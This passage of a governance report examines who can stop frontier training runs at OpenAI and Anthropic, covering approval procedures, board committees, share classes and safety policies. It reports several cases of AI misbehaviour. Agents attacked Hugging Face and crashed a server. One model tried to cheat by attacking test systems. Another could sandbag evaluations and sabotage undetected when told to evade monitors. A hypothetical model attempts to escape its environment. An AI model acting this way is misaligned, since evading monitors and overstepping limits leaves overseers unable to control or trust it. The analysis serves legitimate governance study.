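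Each company would benefit from a measure that restricted its rivals first, so neither side's technical arguments are disinterested. Kaplan's arguments are still persuasive, but they count against using perplexity alone, not against adopting a common measure. Anthropic had offered its own metrics in September (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

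Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had usually been too high. The disclosure matters for laws that apply only above a set amount of training compute, and it shows how poorly outsiders can estimate even a simple quantity until the developer publishes it.

### The case for letting developers measure

Only the developer has the scores of its unreleased models, the records of its experiments and the staff who know what went wrong in each one. METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is for outsiders to learn as much. Its team spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team still lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems. If each model generation took four weeks, a model studied for 11 weeks would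 be almost three generations old by the end.

Anthropic gave a respectable reason for its redactions, which was to protect information that could speed up other developers. The model of an AI race suggests that knowing more about rivals' progress can make everyone less careful. METR's estimate of about 1.9 was close to the figure of just under 2 that Anthropic had privately reached by August. The company seems to have measured its own progress competently, even if it gave the public a rounded, more reassuring version.

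Developers have sometimes applied a threshold before they had to, which suggests that they do not always resolve doubts in their own favour. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Anthropic's November determination was also early in the sense that it was based on models that did not yet exist.

Still, neither company has said that such a precaution forced it to halt development. Anthropic made its determination five days after METR published, under a policy that allowed training to continue. When OpenAI treats a model as "High" out of caution, it has to strengthen its safeguards, which is far less disruptive than the halt that follows a "Critical" finding. Caution about a finding that lets development continue is only weak evidence that a company would be as cautious about one that halts it.

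A developer could reduce its own discretion while keeping its data private. It could publish the index, the baseline and a rule for handling uncertainty before it sees the results, and let an outside evaluator do the calculation. The rule might be that the company has crossed a threshold once the top of the 95% confidence interval reaches it. Under that rule, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have meant that the company had crossed a threshold of 2, and nobody would have had to trust a confidential forecast.

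## Who makes the final decision at OpenAI?

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or anyone he designates decides what to do with a model once the company has measured its abilities. A board committee can review the decision, and since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 it has also had the power to halt a release. It is less clear whether it can halt a training run, because OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's powers in detail.

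### From a test result to a decision

Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out the decision procedure. When OpenAI wants to release a model, staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

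If Birch had crossed a threshold, staff would also write a Safeguards Report on how the model might cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group could then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks.

The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. That person decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group. OpenAI added this "for the avoidance of doubt", explaining that the group has no power to "filibuster".

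Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the terms are short to keep perspectives fresh. But they also let leadership drop a troublesome member within a year without dismissing anyone. The Federal Reserve's long terms are meant to prevent this.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive, so colleagues might find out if an executive overruled the group. The public would probably learn less, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases but may redact or summarise them.

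Under Appendix B, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board doesn't have to approve decisions in advance, so a decision stands unless the directors learn of it and act. Changes to the framework go through the same procedure, so the chief executive has the final say over the rules for their own decisions, though the board can reverse those changes too.

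### Much of training falls outside the procedure

OpenAI designed these steps mainly for deployments. They apply to every frontier model it plans to release. They also apply to significant agents for internal use, but only those that substantially advance the frontier of capability. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company chooses a checkpoint to assess during training. Appendix B does not require the group to review an ordinary proposal to start a training run.

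The framework also sets few rules for a model that helps build its successor. When a model reaches "High" in AI self-improvement, the framework's table of safeguards requires only stronger security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and tampering. For "High" hacking ability, OpenAI also requires protections against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. It lists a report on misalignment as a "potential response" for any "High" model that can also carry out long tasks unsupervised, and a capable research agent might fit that description. Otherwise, a model could take over much of the engineering on its successor without anyone having to decide whether it should.

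### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

In 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman and then had to take him back. Two years later, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, lists them with its assessment of how well OpenAI has complied. The most important ones for training and release decisions are:

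- The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings.
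- The corporation must give the Foundation staff and resources free of charge.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the Foundation's board.

The two states also get regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. The Foundation must give the states 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the corporation's mission.

This duty to ignore profits is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance them against its purpose. A director who followed it faithfully would use society's limit on risk from the earlier worked example, which was a hundred times lower than the company's. Not For Private Gain describes the duty as applying to directors. Altman is a director, but Appendix B lets him hand the final decision to someone who isn't.

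### Can the committee stop a training run?

The committee's right to ask questions clearly extends to training. Under the agreements with the two states, the committee oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development includes training, and OpenAI describes its staff's use of models as internal deployment.

It is less clear whether the committee can refuse a dangerous training run. The committee has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security", so it can refuse the run if starting it counts as such an action. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what the phrase covers, and that neither the contract nor the board resolution defining the committee's authority is public.

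The agreements let the committee require the company to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a model's release, which is the only kind of stop they specify. An order to isolate Birch more securely before its training resumes would seem to fit this wording, and the run would have to wait until engineers complied. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the attorneys general mentioned releases and would have mentioned training if they had meant to include it.

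The committee's known actions also concern models being prepared for release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a release. Nobody has published the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays, so it is hard to know whether the committee has ever asked for something the company badly wanted to refuse.

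Some safety decisions may never reach the committee, as the run-up to the Hugging Face attack shows. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a security evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later, and the attack followed. The advice and the decision to resume both concerned the safety of a model in development, but staff seem to have treated them as routine technical matters. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

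On the public evidence, the committee can examine training and internal use, and it can stop a release. It may also be able to stop a training run, but OpenAI should publish the contract if it wants outsiders to rely on that power.

### Two rulebooks and an unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But it mainly covers released models, and it applies to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

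The new framework adds some useful duties. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes. OpenAI must also show the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board any material changes, and publish its reasons for them within 30 days. It says it will present the changes "for oversight" but does not say it will ask for the committee's approval.

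The new framework changes little about who decides. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not name the approver there and refers readers back to Appendix B for more detail.

Not For Private Gain calls the framework OpenAI filed under California law a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework because it leaves out the promise to halt development at the "Critical" level. The omission matters because California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework it files. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing its most serious risks, and that the newer document covers specific legal duties. Both can be true, but then the promise to halt is enforceable mainly through OpenAI's own procedure. Even a $1 million fine would be small for a company that investors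 valued at $852 billion in March.

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training and said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company considered the framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI also announced that, by default, it would now halt a flagged process immediately if its safety and research teams couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert was a false alarm.

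This default moves part of the decision away from the chief executive, because continuing now requires a positive finding and stopping does not. But the company seems to have had trouble following it. When an agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, a person was investigating within 18 minutes. With another 30 minutes for the investigation, the job should have stopped within 48 minutes, but it stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI therefore broke its rule about a month after announcing it, unless the rule did not cover that job or someone wrongly dismissed the alert.

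OpenAI said on 28 September that it was still working on a framework to codify its proposed safety documentation for training runs. Neither that announcement nor its November account of safety reviews is known to have given the final decision to anyone else, so Appendix B appears to be the latest public account of who makes it. Appendix B predates the restructuring, refers to "the Board" as though there were only one, and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

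### Who cleared Astra?

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the strictest part of these rules. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in hacking. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and it released the model two days later.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not. It therefore worked out the safeguards when Astra already needed them. They included encryption of the model's weights, stricter isolation and monitors that can stop unauthorised activity. Not For Private Gain calls this improvised. OpenAI may still have satisfied the rule, which requires only that it specify the safeguards. But within the same few weeks, the company was both setting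 the standard and judging whether Astra met it, while it had a product waiting.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The announcement doesn't identify who reached that judgement, and it mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. Under Appendix B, the group should have made a recommendation and Altman or a delegate should have accepted the remaining risk. The committee may also have reviewed the release, since Kolter had described such final reviews in May. Outsiders can't confirm any of this from the announcement.

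The decision itself was defensible. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

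Releasing GPT-6 Astra meant accepting a real risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes commit sabotage unnoticed. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

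Someone at OpenAI decided that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the public should at least know who made the decision and whether the Safety Advisory Group agreed.

### The committee and its newest member

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, weeks after its top safety executive resigned and the company effectively disbanded his team, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. Altman was one of its first members. He left that September, when Kolter became chair. The other members were then Adam D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. All of them were still on the Foundation's board two years later.

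On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, partly while working at OpenAI, so few directors could judge a training run better.

Christiano is also unusually worried for a director. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he thought the committee could use his expertise at a critical moment.

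Christiano believes that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, but he also thinks a single developer can do a lot to improve matters by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee is not evidence that OpenAI is safe, though it does make the committee more likely to understand what it reads.

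Before Christiano joined the Foundation's board, all of its ten directors except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. If Christiano has stayed off that board, his appointment also fulfils the promise of a second director who serves only the Foundation.

### How independent are the people who decide?

The five independence tests give quite different results for the three approvers.

| Test | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive | Safety and Security Committee |
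|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The chief executive or a delegate | The corporation's board | The Foundation's board |
| Who pays it? | OpenAI | OpenAI | The corporation must supply its staff and resources |
| What does it see? | Staff reports, and deeper tests if it asks | Anything in the company | Whatever it requests, plus the corporation's board meetings through its chair |
| Can it stop the work? | No, it can only recommend | Yes, at any stage | Releases, yes; training, unclear |
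| Who can remove it? | The chief executive, by not reappointing members | The corporation's board | The Foundation's board |

The Safety Advisory Group is the least independent of the bodies involved, though it may see the evidence first. Its members can't prevent a reckless approval, but they can make it embarrassing for the people who grant it.

The committee does much better, but most of the people who can change its membership also run the corporation. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The banks led by David Vélez and Robin Vince are OpenAI customers, and D'Angelo's Quora is another large customer. These interests give directors reasons to stay on good terms with management, but they don't all favour faster development, since unsafe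 models also harm customers.

The Foundation also has a financial interest. Its stake was worth roughly $200 billion by September 2026, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it planned to spend over a year. A Foundation director could sincerely argue that this money would cure diseases and so serve the mission. The rule that bars the corporation's directors from considering shareholders' interests doesn't obviously exclude that argument at the Foundation.

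The committee's weakest point may be its staffing. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. When a lawyer asked Taylor in court whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, he described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without its own analysts, the committee depends on the corporation for the evidence and most of the help in interpreting it, as the 2023 board did.

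### The case for one accountable executive

One reasonable defence of OpenAI's procedure is that someone has to be able to act quickly. If the advisory group could block a decision by failing to meet, it could also block an emergency stop. The clause that lets leadership approve a model without the group also lets leadership halt one. Appendix B adds a fast track for sudden dangers, in which the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

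A chief executive can also direct resources to safety in a way that a committee can't. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. That capacity has to come from other projects, and Appendix B makes leadership responsible for funding the framework. If one group could demand safeguards but another had to provide the resources, the demands might go unmet.

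The third advantage is accountability. When a committee's decision leads to disaster, each member can blame the others. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name a person as the owner of each decision. OpenAI's procedure could easily meet that demand, but the company gives up much of the benefit when it announces a decision like the one on Astra with "we believe" and doesn't say whether Altman or a delegate made it.

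Requiring a second approver would stop some unsafe runs but also block more safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive approves 20 of every 100 unsafe runs and refuses 10 of every 100 safe ones, and that a committee makes mistakes at the same rates. If both have to approve a run and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 in 100 unsafe runs go ahead, but 19 in 100 safe runs are refused. Requiring both approvals is usually better when a mistaken approval could be catastrophic and a mistaken refusal delays work by a few months.

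But the committee's mistakes will be related to the executive's if it reads only what the executive's staff send it. If it catches only a quarter of the executive's wrong approvals, 15 unsafe runs in 100 still go ahead. A clear veto over training would therefore achieve fairly little unless the committee also had its own staff and direct access to the test results.

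## Can Anthropic's trust and safety policy restrain its leaders?

Most of the people who can change the membership of OpenAI's safety committee also sit on the corporation's board. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by letting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, outsiders with no stake in the company, choose most of its directors. In principle, the trustees could elect a board that would fire the chief executive.

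Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who gets to say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance investors' interests against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who wants to stop a dangerous training run has to consider what that would cost investors, but may still conclude that the danger matters more. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore shareholders' finances when they decide on safety.

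### The trustees and the directors they choose

The trust has five seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four people who held seats in late October, when the fifth was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
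- Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of them had served for less than six months when Anthropic went public.

Anthropic designed the trust to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the other trustees, rather than Anthropic's executives, can drop a troublesome trustee at the end of a term. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can do this to a member of the Safety Advisory Group.

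Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' careers support this view. People who have run large institutions may be good at noticing when a company ignores its own procedures, but they would probably need help to judge whether a monitoring system could catch a deceptive model.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. In 2023 they could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan to increase this to a majority in stages. By October 2026 they controlled four of seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists their choices as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with the fourth seat vacant. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela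 Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

The vacancy mattered because it left three directors on each side. A vote could therefore end in a tie, which the chief executive would break under the charter in force at the time. The trustees had the power to appoint a majority of the board, but they did not have that majority until they filled the seat.

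### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's prospectus divides its shares into five classes, which separate ownership of the company from control of it.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
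| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. If every other shareholder opposed the founders' candidate for one of those seats, the candidate would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more shares to the public does not change this. But the founders' votes do not count in elections for the trust's seats, so on a board of seven, the founders control three seats and the trustees control four.

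The founders can keep these votes while owning very little of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. So the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

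The pledges reduce the founders' personal conflict of interest but don't remove it. At Anthropic's planned price of $70 to $78 a share, each founder's stake was worth about $17 billion to $19 billion, and the fifth that each would keep is still more than $3 billion. A founder might also want the shares to rise to have more to give away.

Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. That could help safety, because investors who dislike a pause can't vote the founders out, but it equally protects the founders if they make a reckless decision.

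If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F votes, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share doesn't expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

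Before the listing, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was much weaker than it looked, because a large enough majority of the shareholders it restrained could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Morley and colleagues, who describe this rule as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees.

The rule was hard for outsiders to examine. In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter had a procedure for turning the trust's share into ordinary stock, but it required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time.

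The prospectus filed later that month gave employees a larger role. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them, so employees would hold the deciding votes when the founders and the trustees disagree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' class as voting on specified protections.

OpenAI's employees played a similar part in 2023 without a formal vote, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board gave in. Anthropic's employees have the same financial reason to side with their leaders, since many own shares that could lose value during a long delay.

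Anthropic's employees would at least know more than OpenAI's did. The company promises to give the full text of its regular risk reports to at least 200 employees, and almost all of the text to everyone with ordinary security clearance. In a dispute, Anthropic's trustees could point to a document that the voters had already read.

### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust chooses directors, but Anthropic makes most of its decisions about dangerous models under a separate safety framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all released models, any internal model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale, and any other internal model that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those it has already reported on.

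Approval works as follows:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment that depends on it may go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

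The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the policy, interprets it and approves relevant decisions about training and deployment. The policy has no procedure for settling disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. Directors and trustees ordinarily learn of a decision only after these two have made it.

The trustees receive regular briefings that cover training, but Anthropic does not have to include a model in a Risk Report until it has begun using it. If the company starts using a risky model between reports, it must discuss in the next one whether that decision still looks reasonable. With six months between reports and a new model every six weeks, Anthropic could start using four models before the next report. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones. This shortens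 the wait, but by then Anthropic may already be using the model to help build its successor.

The trustees have a veto in one situation, when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that rivals' models already create much of the danger. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions, and this rule is one way it could do so. OpenAI also has a rule about less careful rivals, but the company itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

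The rule is weak because executives choose which argument to make. A chief executive who wants to continue a dangerous training run needs the trustees' approval if he admits the danger but argues that a rival would do the same anyway. If he persuades himself that the danger is small, he needs only the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval. The rule therefore puts more candid executives under closer supervision and gives all executives a reason to underestimate the risk.

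Trustees who suspect this can request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers, under an April 2026 revision recorded in Anthropic's change log. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. This is much better than the ordinary audits in Gujarat, where the plant chose its own auditor. But reviewers can only criticise a decision, and the training can continue during the review.

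### What follows from crossing the research threshold

Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, at which point the policy calls for several measures. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects, the first of which it had launched by April, and systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous aims. At least one disinterested outside expert must review its Risk Reports.

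The policy also recommends that every company at this threshold restrict how its own people can use its models, "up to and including the company's CEO". This would address a danger ignored by most approval procedures, that an insider could misuse a powerful unreleased model. But this is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

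None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training. The closest thing to a halt is in an appendix on competitors, and it applies only when two things are true:

- Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the research threshold.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

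This makes sense under the race model, in which the leading team can give up some of its lead to improve safety. But Anthropic judges both conditions itself. It might argue that it has no such model yet, since it did not base the November finding on its current models, though the words "will imminently develop" make that hard to argue. It could more easily argue that its lead isn't clear enough, since a rival had been winning over customers with its model only months earlier.

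### The promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic used to promise more. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required a matching set of safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. If the company couldn't implement those safeguards in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered both development and deployment.

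Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main reason for dropping the pause was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

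The argument is sound in some circumstances, as the worked example with a rival showed, but Anthropic conceded that those circumstances had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to face a bad choice later. A narrower revision could have kept the duty to pause, with an exception for when a named rival with weaker safeguards was about to overtake it. Anthropic instead made continuing the default and required a delay only when it is clearly ahead.

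Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. Mowshowitz thought press reports of Anthropic weakening its commitments under competitive pressure left a lot out but did not seem wrong, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

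In Anthropic's defence, a company that no longer expects to keep a promise should say so before anyone relies on it. The new policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But it could always do that without a policy, and the old promise was valuable because it limited the company's freedom to continue.

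The trustees couldn't have vetoed such a change under the current rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The same procedure would apply to any new promise, so the promise would restrain the executives only as long as the board wanted it to.

### A dispute over a training run

Suppose Anthropic has filled all seven board seats and is halfway through reinforcement learning on a new model. In a regular briefing, the trustees learn that the model has tried several times to leave its sealed environment and that the monitors missed some of the attempts. The trustees want a six-week pause. The chief executive thinks the company can install better monitors while training continues.

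The trustees can't order the pause themselves. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They ask for an outside review, and 30 days later the reviewer agrees with them. The chief executive still considers the risk low and doesn't rely on any argument about rivals, so the trustees have no veto.

The trustees turn to the board, where two of the four directors they elected favour a pause. The other two side with the three directors the founders chose, and the proposal fails five to two. The trustees can't tell a director how to vote, but they can remove the two who voted against the pause and elect replacements. If both replacements favour a pause, it passes four to three.

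The founders can't use their 50.1% to reverse those appointments, so they ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes two-thirds of the employees' votes. If only 60% support the founders, the pause goes ahead. With 70% support, the founders win the dispute over the run, and the trustees may also lose their power over the board.

Delay would also help the founders. If the briefing came two weeks after the first escape attempt, the review took 30 days and the search for new directors took three weeks, the board would vote 65 days after the attempt. The training might be finished by then. Skipping the review would save a month, but the trustees would have to rely on their own technical judgement when replacing two directors.

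The founders and senior researchers could also threaten to leave. If five of the seven founders left for good, their controlling share would disappear after 90 days, and the trustees would have more formal power over a company that had lost most of its leaders. OpenAI's directors gave in to a similar threat in 2023.

The dispute might never get that far. A chief executive who knows that the trustees can replace most of the board has a good reason to offer them a compromise, such as a two-week pause and better monitors. But this works only if the trustees learn of the problem early and the chief executive believes they would use that power.

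### Strong powers over the wrong decision

The independence tests show how differently Anthropic treats the people who decide and the people who are supposed to restrain them.

| Test | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The board appoints the chief executive; the officer is a member of staff | The existing trustees |
| Who pays it? | Anthropic, and the chief executive also owns about 240 million shares | Trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic |
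| What does it see? | Anything in the company | Risk Reports, internal comments, regular briefings and any outside reviews it requests |
| Can it stop the work? | Yes, at any stage | Only when the case for continuing relies heavily on rivals; otherwise it has to work through the board |
| Who can remove it? | The board can remove the chief executive | The other trustees; founders and employees together can overrule it |

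The trust is arguably the strongest internal check described so far. Anthropic's trustees should gain nothing when a risky model raises the share price, whereas OpenAI's Foundation owns a large stake in the business and most of its directors have commercial ties to the company or its market. The trustees don't depend on Anthropic's executives for reappointment, and they can replace a majority of the board without asking investors. Anthropic also needs their approval for the outside reviewers it selects to examine its Risk Reports. OpenAI's committee is not known to have a similar power.

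This kind of independence also carries a risk. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that warns of "the Ben & Jerry's risk", in which the guardians of a company's mission harm investors and end up damaging the mission too. The name refers to the ice cream maker, which the conglomerate Unilever bought in 2000 on terms that let independent directors choose their own successors and override Unilever on the brand's social mission. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors. If they forced a badly judged pause and its researchers left for a less careful company, the public could be worse off. The employees' vote provides some protection against that, but it also makes the trust easier to defeat when it is right.

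The stronger objection is that the trust mainly governs appointments. The chief executive and an employee decide whether to approve a training run, and they must do so within days. The trustees usually hear about the decision afterwards. Their most powerful response is to replace directors, but that could cause a crisis over a problem that a six-week delay would have solved, so they may reasonably hesitate even when they think the run is unsafe.

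Anthropic could fix much of this without changing its share structure. It already requires the trust's approval when an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision. It could require the same approval before it starts a frontier training run or lets a new model work on its successor, whatever argument the executives rely on.

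## Who can refuse at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI?

At Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the people who can refuse a training run are executives, or committees made up largely of their colleagues. The AI work is part of larger companies that also sell other things, from advertising to rocket launches. No trust or nonprofit has authority over these companies, whereas Anthropic's trustees can at least replace directors who ignore them.

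### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. At least four groups have some say in the safety of its models. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the first two as they stood early in 2026, and a report on responsible AI by Google (2026) describes the others:

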